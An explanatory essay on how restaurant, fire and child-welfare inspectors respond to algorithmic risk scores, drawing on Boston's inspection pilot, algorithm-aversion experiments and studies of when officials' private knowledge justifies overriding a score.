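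Dubai Municipality is introducing a system that scans customer reviews for signs of food poisoning, pests and poor hygiene and ranks the cases for its inspectors, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai restaurants to face AI food safety checks with cameras* (2026). Boston's pilot suggests that such a system should have to outperform a simple average of past violations, and that testing whether it does takes many more than 57 visits.

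### Did the inspectors have better reasons?

An inspector may sensibly pass over a dirtier restaurant if the visit would take too long or another restaurant matters more. After the pilot, city staff asked inspectors why they had not kept to the docket, and the inspectors most often cited distance. They said that the added restaurants had been chosen without regard to distance, and that they had tried to go to the nearest places while putting the riskiest first. The department did encourage them to group their visits, but ranked this below finding health risks.

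Glaeser and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing how far inspectors travelled to their next restaurant with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant on a model's list. The unvisited one was often closer. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because the comparison covers only one trip at a time. An inspector planning a whole day might pass a nearby restaurant to reach a street with four others, which would look like a needless detour in this comparison.

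Inspectors may also have been trying to catch up on overdue visits. The restaurants that only they had ranked had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 days for the simple model's and 153 for the Yelp model's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among all the ranked restaurants, those the inspectors visited had waited an average of 181 days and those they skipped 172, so their choices did little to clear the backlog.

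Inspectors also did not seem to concentrate on serious violations or busy restaurants. Restaurants from the models' lists had more violations at all three levels than those the inspectors chose, including about 1.5 versus 1.1 at Level III, though these differences were also small and uncertain. Glaeser and colleagues used the number of Yelp reviews as a sign of popularity, reasoning that a dirty kitchen endangers more people when it serves more customers. The restaurants that inspectors visited had an average of 141 reviews, and those they skipped had 158.

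The inspectors appear to have followed their own sense of what a dirty restaurant looks like. People involved in the pilot told the researchers that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, older businesses and cheaper places. The lists partly support this. Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple model and 1.7 for the Yelp model, and 10 percent of them were chains, compared with 4 percent and none. Most of the other differences were small, and Glaeser and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

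They consider other explanations less likely. Algorithm aversion fits poorly because the inspectors had not heard of an algorithm and, according to the department, were enthusiastic about using data. Friendship with owners is also a doubtful explanation, since inspectors changed wards every two years and often visited the same restaurant less than twice a year.

Some possible reasons for overriding the models remain untested. The 2019 draft notes that both models were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and that some inspection departments are sensitive about this kind of targeting. In these data, an inspector who spread visits more evenly for fairness would look the same as one who ignored useful advice. The researchers wrote in 2019 that their findings did not imply that inspectors were making poor decisions. By 2022 they had checked distance, delay,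 severity and popularity, and were more critical. The published version takes a middle position, concluding that inspectors overrode the models partly with other aims in mind but did not substantially advance those aims overall.

### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of results for restaurants that inspectors skipped, known as the selective labels problem. Inspectors skipped more than 70 percent of the restaurants that only a model had ranked. They may have known enough about the restaurants the models added to visit the dirty ones and skip the clean ones. In that case, the averages of 11.7 and 11.8 would exaggerate how dirty the restaurants on the models' lists were, and some of the overrides would have been sensible.

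Glaeser and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing ranks. If inspectors had taken only the top of the models' lists, the restaurants they visited from those lists should have had better ranks than the ones they visited from the inspectors' lists. Their ranks were about one place worse, a difference that could be due to chance. But the same analysis found no measurable relation between a restaurant's rank within the top 20 and its violations. Similar ranks are therefore poor evidence that the restaurants had similar violations, and we can't tell from ranks whether an inspector used private information.

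Inspectors' selection could explain the Yelp model's entire advantage only if the 79 restaurants they skipped from its list averaged about 5 weighted violations, less than half the average at the 29 they visited. The figure for the simple model is almost the same. Both figures assume that the restaurants inspectors picked themselves but did not visit resembled the ones they picked and visited. Inspectors would have needed to be very good at spotting clean restaurants among the added ones, while filling their own lists with restaurants that were not especially dirty. That combination seems unlikely, but only visits to a random sample of the skipped restaurants could have ruled it out.

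The rankings may also not fairly measure inspectors' ability to predict violations. The head inspector asked for the order in which they intended to inspect, which may reflect routes and habits as much as risk. Glaeser and colleagues reply that inspectors had instructions to put risky restaurants first, and an incentive to do so, because a complaint about a neglected restaurant would mean an extra visit at short notice. But inspectors normally decided where to go as the day went on, and a list written before a two-week period may be worse than the choices they would ordinarily have made, so the comparison is a fair test of planned schedules but a less fair one of inspectors' judgment.

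The city changed the procedure halfway through because inspectors could not finish their dockets. The data team filled the lists for the last two periods with leftover restaurants, up to a maximum of 47, so the lists no longer had an equal mix of sources. The models' advantage was similar in the first two periods alone, so this change probably does not explain it.

Inspectors both chose the restaurants and recorded the violations, which also complicates the comparison. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee 2014), a study of Florida restaurants, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. If Boston's inspectors mostly listed places they already knew, they may have recorded fewer violations there for that reason alone. A 27 percent difference on a base of 6.8 would account for just under 2 of the 5 points.

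The size of the gap also depends on how restaurants on more than one list are counted. In the 2019 draft, restaurants on the inspectors' lists averaged 8.2 weighted violations, and those on the models' lists averaged about 4.0 to 4.5 more. These figures differ from the later ones partly because the researchers initially counted a restaurant under every method that had ranked it. The later average of 6.8 leaves out restaurants that a model had also ranked, which tended to be the dirtiest. The earlier method gives a fairer picture of the inspectors' lists as a whole, but the later one is better for judging overrides, because restaurants on both lists cancel out when the override gain is calculated.

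The evidence suggests that inspectors relied too little on the models, though the average loss per override was probably less than five points. About 20 visits per inspector are too few to show whether any particular inspector overrode the models well.

### After the pilot

Boston continued to use a model, and from June 2016 inspectors prioritized restaurants using its predictions, according to the City of Boston's *2016 Year in Review* (2017), which also reports that the number of inspections that found critical violations rose by 20 to 25 percent. DrivenData's *Using Yelp reviews to flag restaurant health risks* adds that the city found about 60 percent of the most critical violations earlier than before. Neither account describes a comparison group or says how often inspectors followed the predictions. Stricter inspections or more visits could have produced some of the increase.

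Boston gave inspectors a weekly spreadsheet of restaurants with a high likelihood of violations, as information rather than as an instruction. Michelle Tat, then the city's chief data scientist, said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Finding the Rat* that her team was not sure anyone was using the spreadsheet until it broke and inspectors flooded them with questions about why it had not updated.

The story shows that Boston's inspectors had some interest in data, but also how little the city knew about the way they used it. The requests proved that some inspectors opened the file, but they might have been following it, checking it against their own plans, or just looking up addresses. The city would have learned much more from a record of which restaurants each inspector added and dropped.

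After a few years, the city dropped the programme and went back to setting priorities only by the number of inspections due and by complaints about specific incidents.

### What other departments said

Kim and colleagues also interviewed inspection departments elsewhere to find out whether Boston was unusual. By the 2022 draft they had reached 29 departments, covering 37 of the 100 largest American cities, and by publication they had reached 55. All 55, including those that had run pilots with data, gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to inspect.

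The first 29 departments gave more detailed answers. About three quarters of them were behind on their inspections, and a similar share told inspectors to put likely violators first. Seven used some form of data to help decide where to inspect first. Two of them had run pilots with richer outside data, such as posts on Twitter, and every department that had tried a more sophisticated method later abandoned it for a simpler one. Departments that used no model mostly believed that they lacked the data or the technical skill, but all of them had records of past inspections, the only data that Boston's simple model required.

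More than 70 percent of the 29 departments rated inspector discretion as 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of importance. Their managers mostly argued that inspectors know the businesses. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier when the season begins and are then more likely to neglect hygiene, which an inspector would anticipate and software might not. Another said that the same temperature fault is more dangerous in a small restaurant, where food may sit out for hours, than in a fast-food outlet that sells thousands of hamburgers a day. Managers also mentioned driving time, and two departments said that discretion protects inspectors from burnout. These reasons are plausible, but they are managers' opinions, and the interviews did not test whether inspectors in those cities chose well.

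Many inspectors whose departments offered them a tool made little use of it. In one department, about a third of inspectors used the software regularly. Another department surveyed its 36 inspectors and found that 39 percent had never used the algorithm's recommendations. Only four looked at them every week, and most of the other users did so monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district. Mid-career inspectors were the most likely to have used the recommendations. Six of the eight with three to six years in the department had done so, as had six of the seven with six to nine years. The share was lower among newcomers (four of seven) and those with more than 12 years (five of ten), but the groups are all too small to support firm conclusions.

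Dislike of the tool does not seem to be the main reason. In the same department's survey, 47 percent of inspectors called it useful or extremely useful, 44 percent were neutral, and 6 percent said it was not useful. The department believed the recommendations identified more violations than inspectors did. It also reported that an earlier version using Twitter data had been 64 percent more effective.

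## Why do officials stop following a model after a few errors?

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who wanted to explain why many professionals kept relying on their own judgment even though studies since the 1950s had mostly found statistical formulas more accurate than experts. A review of 136 such studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at 10 percent. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

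### The forecasting experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played business-school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's eventual percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's percentile from these facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, one made 15 predictions itself and saw the true results, one did both, and one did neither.

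Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for the next ten applicants. After choosing, they predicted all ten results and earned a dollar for each counted prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants' were off by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Most of those who could compare its results with their own had seen that it was more accurate. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in themselves was between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four groups, whether or not they had seen their own errors.

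Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when online participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again. It also appeared when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the only cause.

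The effect was not always large. In the repeated experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of these, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent chose it if they had.

Some loss of confidence was also reasonable, because people had expected far too much. Participants who had seen no predictions guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. The true averages were 6 for the model and 2 for participants. People who had seen both perform guessed roughly half as many for each. They still expected the model to do much better than they would, but they were less willing to bet on it than those who had seen no predictions.

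### What a little control changes

The same researchers then tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could adjust its predictions. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal publication 2018), 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent of those who could overrule half of the predictions.

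In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they could not change. More people chose it when they could adjust its predictions, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The share was 71 percent when the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when it was 2.

A third experiment tested whether people would stay with the model after feedback. Participants used it for ten predictions, learned how far off these had been, and chose a method for ten more. Over 80 percent in every group kept using the model in some form. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who could change the model's predictions freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own. Participants picked these methods themselves, which could explain some of the gap, but people offered limited adjustments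 also did better overall than people offered unlimited ones.

People seem to want control over predictions made by other people as well as by algorithms. In a supplementary study of about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's predictions and others another person's, and stated the same average error for both. When participants could not change the predictions, 46 percent accepted the model's and 21 percent the person's. When they could adjust them slightly, the shares rose to 69 and 41 percent.

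### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

In that study, people were more willing to use an algorithm than a fellow human being. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached a similar conclusion from six experiments, in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

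Suppose an inspector thinks a restaurant has a 20 percent chance of a violation, sees a score of 40 percent, and settles on 25 percent. The inspector has moved 5 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to use it. Those experiments also made people rely on the model entirely or not at all, whereas Logg and colleagues let them combine the advice with their own view. People may well be willing to use an algorithm at first and reject it once they see it err, especially when they cannot correct it.

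How far these findings apply to officials is uncertain. Dietvorst and colleagues tested students and online workers who had no experience of the task and no facts that the model lacked. In the admissions task, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the true results, so they had little skill to contribute. The 2016 paper notes that large adjustments may make predictions more accurate when forecasters hold important information of their own, and calls for tests with professionals. But expertise does not guarantee better use of a model. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse.

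### How much should three misses count?

Suppose an inspector finds violations on 25 percent of the visits they choose themselves, and the agency's analysts say that a new list will raise the rate to 40 percent. The inspector thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the analysts are right, and assumes that otherwise the list is no better than their own choices. On the first three visits from the list, the inspector finds no violations.

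A list with a 40 percent hit rate produces three misses in a row with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. A list with a 25 percent hit rate does so with probability 0.75³ = 0.422. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two:

new odds = 4 × (0.216 / 0.422) ≈ 2

The inspector should still put the odds that the list is the better guide at about 2 to 1. Each further miss multiplies those odds by 0.8 and each hit multiplies them by 1.6, so one hit makes up for two misses.

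| Results from the list so far | Odds that its hit rate is 40 percent | Chance of a hit on the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 37% |
| One miss | 3.2 to 1 | 36% |
| Three misses | 2 to 1 | 35% |
| Three misses, then a hit | 3.3 to 1 | 36% |
| Seven misses | 0.8 to 1 | 32% |

Even after seven misses, the list is worth following, because this inspector never considered that it might be worse than their own choices. Suppose instead that a bad list would have a hit rate of only 10 percent. Three misses would cut the odds that the list is good from 4:1 to about 1.2:1, and the chance of a hit on the next visit would fall to 26 percent, just above the inspector's own 25. After a fourth miss it would be 23 percent, and the inspector would do better without the list. A few misses can therefore justify dropping a list, but only if there was already a fair chance that it was very bad.

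Where violations are rare, a few misses are even weaker evidence against the model. If an inspector starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the list's hit rate is 20 percent rather than 14 percent, three misses in a row lower those odds only to 3.2 to 1.

It also matters how the inspector came to notice the misses. Over 20 visits, the chance of three misses in a row at some point is 93 percent for a list with a 40 percent hit rate and over 99 percent for a list with a 25 percent hit rate. An inspector who remembers only that a run like this occurred has learned almost nothing about the list's hit rate, and the odds should stay at about 3.7 to 1. The inspector's own choices would produce these runs even more often, but people in the 2015 experiments rarely lost confidence in themselves after seeing their own errors.

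### When a single error should count for more

One error can be strong evidence of a fault when a working system would almost never produce it. Suppose the list sends an inspector to a restaurant that closed a year ago. Perhaps one listed restaurant in 1,000 will be closed if the city's register of closures reaches the model properly, and one in 20 if that link has failed. A closed restaurant is then 50 times as likely to be listed if the link has failed, so an inspector who had put the odds of a failure at 1 to 20 should now put them at 2.5 to 1.

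A fault such as listing closed restaurants will recur until someone fixes it, whereas an ordinary prediction error is little evidence about the next visit. The inspector should report the fault and distrust the scores it affects. In this case, the inspector should check whether restaurants are still open, but may have no reason to doubt how the model ranks those that are.

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* describes a case from children's services in Britain. A practitioner went to a school to discuss a child whom a data tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. The tool's data were often out of date, so her distrust of its records was well founded. A run of visits that found no problem would have been a weaker reason for distrust.

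A risk score can be correct even when a low-risk case ends badly. If a score correctly gives each of 100 restaurants a 2 percent chance of a dangerous violation, about two of them will have one. An inspector who remembers one of these has no evidence that the score was wrong. Snow asked the people she interviewed to imagine that a tool rated a boy as low risk, but that in an almost identical case the week before, a child left without help had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would treat the new case more cautiously. Snow interprets this as recall bias, in which a vivid memory distorts judgment, though she cannot rule out that they were sensibly updating their beliefs. The earlier case would be good evidence against the score if both files contained the same warning sign and the tool had ignored it.

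### Trusting advice that agrees

Officials also reject advice from systems they have never seen fail. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on invented emergencies, such as a robbery at a cash machine. Each officer saw which of two places a mock AI system recommended for intercepting the fleeing suspects, then chose between them. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place most officers would favour, and they randomly varied whether the system recommended that place and whether it gave a reason.

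The officers completed 294 of these exercises and rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Advice that matched police intuition scored about 5.25. Advice that went against it scored 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The effect of explanations could easily be due to chance. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence that supports what one already thinks. But an unbiased officer would also trust the system less when it disagrees. Suppose the officer and the system each pick the right place 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 84 percent of the time, but when they disagree, the system is right only 50 percent of the time. The study recorded what officers believed and chose, but it had no correct answers to compare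 these with, so it could not distinguish bias from good sense. The officers were not hostile to the system, since they rated even the advice they liked least above the middle of the scale.

### What caseworkers said about their scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on how officials reason, because it uses transcripts of what they said to each other while deciding. The transcripts come from meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate, much as an inspectorate decides which complaints deserve a visit. The county gave some teams, chosen at random, a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report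 before opening the score.

When the score matched their view, the caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful, and one called them useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

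Ignoring middling scores may do little harm when a team judges each report separately, because such scores do not clearly favor either decision. It could do more harm when an inspectorate can visit only half of its premises, because the cutoff then falls in the middle of the ranking, where small differences between scores determine which premises get a visit.

When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for flaws in the score. They complained that it missed the context and gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts such as alcohol use. Some of these complaints were correct. The model did not use the new report at all, so a fresh injury described there could not raise the score. Other complaints were mistaken, such as when caseworkers attributed a high score to the parents' criminal records, which the model did not include.

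High scores changed only two decisions, and both times the team became more cautious. In one case, a score of 16 led a caseworker to urge colleagues to reconsider a report of physical abuse that they had planned to drop. Overall, the scores had no measurable association with the decisions. The teams may still have been right, because the score predicted removal from home, and a team might reasonably investigate a child who is unlikely to be removed. Even at the highest score, the predicted chance of removal was only 35 percent.

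Nothing in these conversations suggests that the caseworkers had turned against the model because of its past errors. The tool was new and its predictions covered two years, so they could hardly have done so. Eiermann and colleagues also found no resistance to the tool on principle. The evidence comes from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

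### Using a tool selectively

Snow's interviews suggest that many officials combine a tool's output with their own judgment. She spoke to 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools. Nine described doing this, five said the tool had no effect on their decisions, and one deferred to it in some cases. Some people fell into more than one group. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool in their daily work, so their answers were partly guesses about what they would do.

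Officials who used a tool tended to understand what data it drew on and to admit that people also miss things, while those who ignored it often knew little about how it worked. Some of those who ignored it expected it to be perfect, and one objected that she could not be sure it was accurate every time.

Two practitioners had the same tool and the same outdated data. One ignored the tool after complaining repeatedly without result. The other, who had joined a trial to make the data more current, kept using the tool and worked around the fault by asking partner organizations for fresh information two weeks before she needed it. This fits the finding that people accept an imperfect model if they have some control over it, though two people are weak evidence and their attitudes may have differed from the start.

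### Inspectors whose software proposes the verdict

De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, 82 of whom worked with a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations during a visit, and the system generated a verdict on whether the business complied, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. INSPECT did not produce risk scores for choosing premises.

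INSPECT users reported applying rules slightly more strictly, which is called a more "legal" style of enforcement. They also reported taking more account of the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, and feeling that they had less discretion, but these results were less certain. There was no clear difference in how much they explained rules to businesses or considered their circumstances. All the associations were weak (standardized coefficients of around 0.1), and lower perceived discretion did not explain the stricter style.

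The agency did not assign INSPECT at random, so the inspectors who used it may already have differed from those who did not. The survey had no questions about how often users disagreed with a verdict or sought permission to change it. It therefore gives some reason to think that software can affect how inspectors enforce rules, but little evidence about why they might stop following a risk score.

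### Which explanations fit inspectors best

Inspectors see a model's errors more directly than caseworkers do. They learn on the day of the visit whether a high-scoring restaurant has a violation, and every wasted trip reminds them that the score can be wrong. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, inspectors should be especially likely to lose faith in the model.

There is little direct evidence that officials stop following a model after a few errors. The Boston pilot could not test this, because the inspectors did not know that an algorithm had chosen any of the restaurants. In another department, many inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations, so they cannot have stopped after a few bad experiences of their own. Use of a score may also decline over time for reasons unrelated to errors.

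A preference for one's own judgment fits the evidence better. Boston's inspectors favoured restaurants on their own lists, and the police officers and caseworkers trusted advice more when it matched their own view. Officials can have this preference without having seen the model make an error, and it can be sensible when they have information that the model lacks. It probably wasn't sensible in Boston, because the restaurants that inspectors preferred had fewer violations.

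Some complaints about missing context are true, so each one deserves its own check. A lack of control may also make officials more likely to stop following a model, but the best evidence for this comes from people with no professional experience.

An agency could use its own records to distinguish the first two explanations. If errors cause inspectors to stop following the list, they should follow it less after visiting a listed restaurant that turns out to be clean, and they should react less strongly when a restaurant they chose themselves is clean. If they simply prefer their own judgment, they will depart from the list from the first week, regardless of what they find on early visits.

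## What can an inspector know that the score leaves out?

An inspector's preference for their own judgment can improve results if it rests on private information about the premises. That information can fill four kinds of gap in a risk score:

- Missing facts: nobody has recorded something relevant, such as that a shop sells only packaged food.
- Recent changes: a restaurant has a new owner, or a busy season has begun, since the agency last updated its data.
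- Consequences: the score estimates how likely a fire or violation is, but not how much harm it would do.
- Other aims: the agency also wants to save travel time, deter violations or treat neighbourhoods fairly.

A score is less accurate when it leaves out relevant facts or recent changes. Even a perfectly accurate score covers only the likelihood of a violation. Inspectors should also weigh the consequences of a violation and the other aims of enforcement when deciding where to go next, and these can justify overriding the score.

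### Missing facts

Suppose a city's model gives every small food shop in a district a 40 percent chance of a violation, because inspectors have found violations on 40 percent of past visits to such shops. One of the shops sells only sealed snacks and bottled drinks, so nobody there handles open food and its true risk may be near 5 percent. An inspector who knows this can visit a shop with a score of 30 percent instead. That raises the chance of finding a violation by about 25 percentage points, although the scores alone would suggest a drop of 10.

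The 40 percent figure is still correct as an average. If one shop in ten sells only packaged food, the other nine have an average risk of about 44 percent. Recording what each shop sells would improve all ten scores, and the city would need to collect this information only once.

Some of the facts a score leaves out are already in the agency's files. Chicago's inspectors write a narrative report on the violations they find, but the city's food model has no input based on these reports. Kannan and colleagues suggest using them to work out which ingredients a restaurant uses, whether it keeps food on display before serving it, and how long ago a pest control company last visited.

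Staff know other facts that a score can leave out. DSSG Fellowship's *Data-Driven Inspections for Safer Housing in San Jose, California* describes a model for choosing the next 300 properties to inspect, about three months of work. Conversations with city staff gave the analysts ideas for inputs, such as whether the owner had gone a long time without taking out a building permit. Once a fact like this is in the model, knowing it no longer gives an inspector an advantage over the score.

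A building with no recorded violations may simply not have been inspected. In Paterson, New Jersey, the fire department is short of staff and concentrates its inspections on buildings with complaints or registered violations. In *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections*, Aalto, Choudhury and colleagues used records for the year to June 2026 to test a model that picked 100 properties a month. The department had inspected 344 of the 1,200 picks independently of the model, and found severe violations at 29 percent of them. The model's picks accounted for 66 percent of all the severe violations the department found that year, compared with 56 percent for the best simple rule. The department did not inspect the other 856 picks, so their condition is unknown. Aalto and colleagues warn against treating them as safe and recommend a field test that includes buildings the department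 has rarely or never inspected.

Before adjusting a score for some fact, an inspector needs to know whether the score already reflects it, which can be hard to find out. Pittsburgh's fire bureau uses a model from Carnegie Mellon University that scores commercial buildings from 1 to 10. Michael Madaio, who ran the project, explained in Route Fifty's *How AI helps predict fire risk* (2020) that the analysis shows which facts matter most overall, but not which matter most for a particular property. An inspector who moves a building up the list because of its past fires may therefore be counting them twice.

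### Recent changes

After a restaurant changes hands, its record describes how the previous owner ran the kitchen. If that owner's violations gave it a score of 35 percent, an inspector who hears of the sale should usually lower the estimate towards the average for all restaurants, which was about 14 percent in Chicago's data. The old record remains informative if the same cooks are still using the same equipment. A licensing database can show that a sale took place, but learning who stayed usually takes a visit or a telephone call.

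A model could more easily include the busy season near a baseball stadium, which one manager gave as an example of what software might miss. Game schedules are public, so analysts could count the home games due near each restaurant in the next two weeks. Chicago's model already includes the day's high temperature, and a study by Kannan and colleagues gives some support for that choice. In 8,783 routine inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains, inspectors recorded more faults in food temperature and storage in warmer months, after allowing for differences between chains.

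Inspection rules sometimes change even though the restaurants have not. In July 2018 Chicago replaced its food code. Inspectors had to apply the new code from the first day, but they had recorded all of the model's training data under the old one. A year later, Kannan and colleagues pointed out that there might be too few results under the new code to retrain the model, since inspectors visit some restaurants only once every year or two. They suggested matching the old violation codes to the new ones.

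Alkhatib and Bernstein use the theory of street-level bureaucracy to argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* that officials refine their criteria as they reason through an unfamiliar case, while algorithms do not. An inspector who visits a new kind of food business can start looking for its particular hazards straight away. The risk score can't reflect those hazards until analysts have enough results to retrain the model.

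### Likelihood and consequences

A risk score for fires normally estimates only the chance of a fire. To compare buildings by the harm they threaten, an agency also needs the likely loss:

expected loss = probability of a fire × loss if there is one

In an invented example, the two rankings disagree:

| | Probability of a fire | Loss if there is one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 2% | 500,000 | 10,000 |
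| Building B, beside a fire station | 3% | 200,000 | 6,000 |

A list sorted by likelihood puts building B first, but building A should come first because its expected loss is higher. The nearby fire station keeps B's expected loss down because a crew would arrive within minutes. If the station were far away and a fire at B would cost 400,000, B's expected loss would be 12,000 and it should come first. The inspector does not need precise figures, since A should come first as long as a fire at B would cost less than about 333,000.

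A city has the addresses of its fire stations and buildings, so it can easily calculate the distance from each building to the nearest station. Calculating the distances is more reliable than depending on each inspector's memory. Distance belongs in the estimate of the loss from a fire, because a nearby station does not make a fire less likely to start. The number of floors or hospital beds is just as easy to include.

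Other facts are visible only on site, such as a chained emergency exit, boxes stacked against a heater, or a closed sprinkler valve. They may appear and disappear within a week, so databases are unlikely to record them. An inspector who notices a chained exit has a good reason to deal with that building before one with a higher score.

Pittsburgh's scores cover only the likelihood of a fire, and officials account for the consequences themselves. According to Route Fifty, they can filter the map of scores to show only hospitals or high-rise apartments. Real fire risks are much lower than the invented ones. Carnegie Mellon University gives a base rate of 0.20 percent for fire incidents in the city, so a building with a 2 percent risk would be ten times as likely as average to have one.

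The university compares this base rate of 0.20 percent with the 31 percent of fire incidents (14 of 45) that occurred at properties the model had rated medium or high risk. These numbers are not comparable, because the first is a share of properties and the second is a share of fires. To judge the model, we would need to know what share of all properties it rated medium or high. If it was 10 percent, those properties had about three times as many fires as chance would predict, but if it was 31 percent, the ratings were no better than chance.

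### What an inspection can prevent

A large expected loss does not justify a visit if the inspector cannot reduce it. Suppose an inspection would remove 10 percent of the expected loss at building A and 40 percent at building B. It would then save 1,000 at A and 2,400 at B, so B should come first after all.

*Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* describes how The Lab @ DC, a research team in the Washington, DC, government, ranked commercial buildings, including larger apartment blocks, by fire risk and divided them into eight groups. The ranking predicted fires well: buildings in the top three groups were far more likely to burn than the rest. In a randomized test, the team then gave fire inspectors lists of the roughly 1,500 buildings in the top group, but the inspectors did not find more violations than usual.

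The Lab @ DC offers two explanations. Violations are common in commercial buildings, so inspectors were likely to find some wherever they went. They also may not enter some of the riskiest spaces, such as apartment kitchens, where fires are most likely to start. The score measured the risk of a fire, but inspectors could record only the faults they could see. Buildings in the top half of the ranking did have more violations than those in the bottom half, and the city now shows inspectors only whether a building is in the "high" or "low" half. Firefighters use the scores to plan how they would fight a fire in a high-risk building, and this use does not depend on whether an inspector could have found a violation there.

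An agency can also build severity into the score by choosing which violations the score predicts. The Paterson model predicts only severe violations. The San Jose team concentrated on dangers such as fire hazards and exposed wiring, and gave no priority to cars parked in front yards.

Chicago's model treats all 14 critical violations alike. In the city's records from 2010 to 2018, Kannan and colleagues counted 4,418 citations for food temperature and 8 for failing to keep staff with infections away from food. A score based on such records mostly reflects the common violations. An inspector who hears that a restaurant's cooks come to work sick should not take a low score as reassurance.

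Officials can also misjudge consequences. Glaeser and colleagues quote an interview with the manager who worried more about temperature faults in small restaurants than in fast-food outlets. The manager's figures were 400 hamburgers a day for the small restaurant and 4,000 for the fast-food outlet. At those volumes, a fault in the small restaurant would do more total harm only if each of its hamburgers were more than ten times as dangerous.

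### Aims outside the prediction

Travel time can make a lower-scoring restaurant the better choice. Suppose a restaurant with a 40 percent chance of a violation takes two hours to inspect, including the drive. In the same two hours, the inspector could visit two neighbouring restaurants with a 25 percent chance each and expect to find 0.5 violations instead of 0.4. Pittsburgh's map shows inspectors whether another high-risk building is close to the one they are visiting, and route-planning software could do the same calculation for a whole day. Inspectors do not necessarily judge distance well themselves, since those in Boston gave it as their main reason for leaving the list but often passed over a closer restaurant that was on it.

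Deterrence is harder to include because it concerns violations that never happen. A model is trained on data from years when every owner might have expected a visit. If owners with low scores come to believe that nobody will inspect them, some may become careless, and that data will not show it. An inspector can't easily judge this either, because it depends on what happens at premises that nobody visits.

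Kannan and colleagues argue that a high hit rate is a doubtful goal because it may mean either that inspectors are finding more of the violations or that inspections are failing to prevent them. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to identify restaurants whose customers later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found critical violations on 52.3 percent of the 132 visits it prompted, compared with 22.7 percent of 9,495 routine inspections. But FINDER can flag a restaurant only after people seem to have fallen ill, whereas a routine inspection may prevent the illness.

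Fairness is another aim that is missing from a model unless someone adds it. Both of Boston's models were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, so Glaeser and colleagues concluded that managers have to decide explicitly what limits fairness requires. If managers leave this to inspectors, each will apply their own idea of fairness, and nobody will be able to tell it from favouritism.

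### When a score measures the inspector

Some scores are also distorted by factors other than the risk at the premises. Chicago's food inspection model uses the inspector's group as an input, so its scores partly measure how strict the inspectors are.

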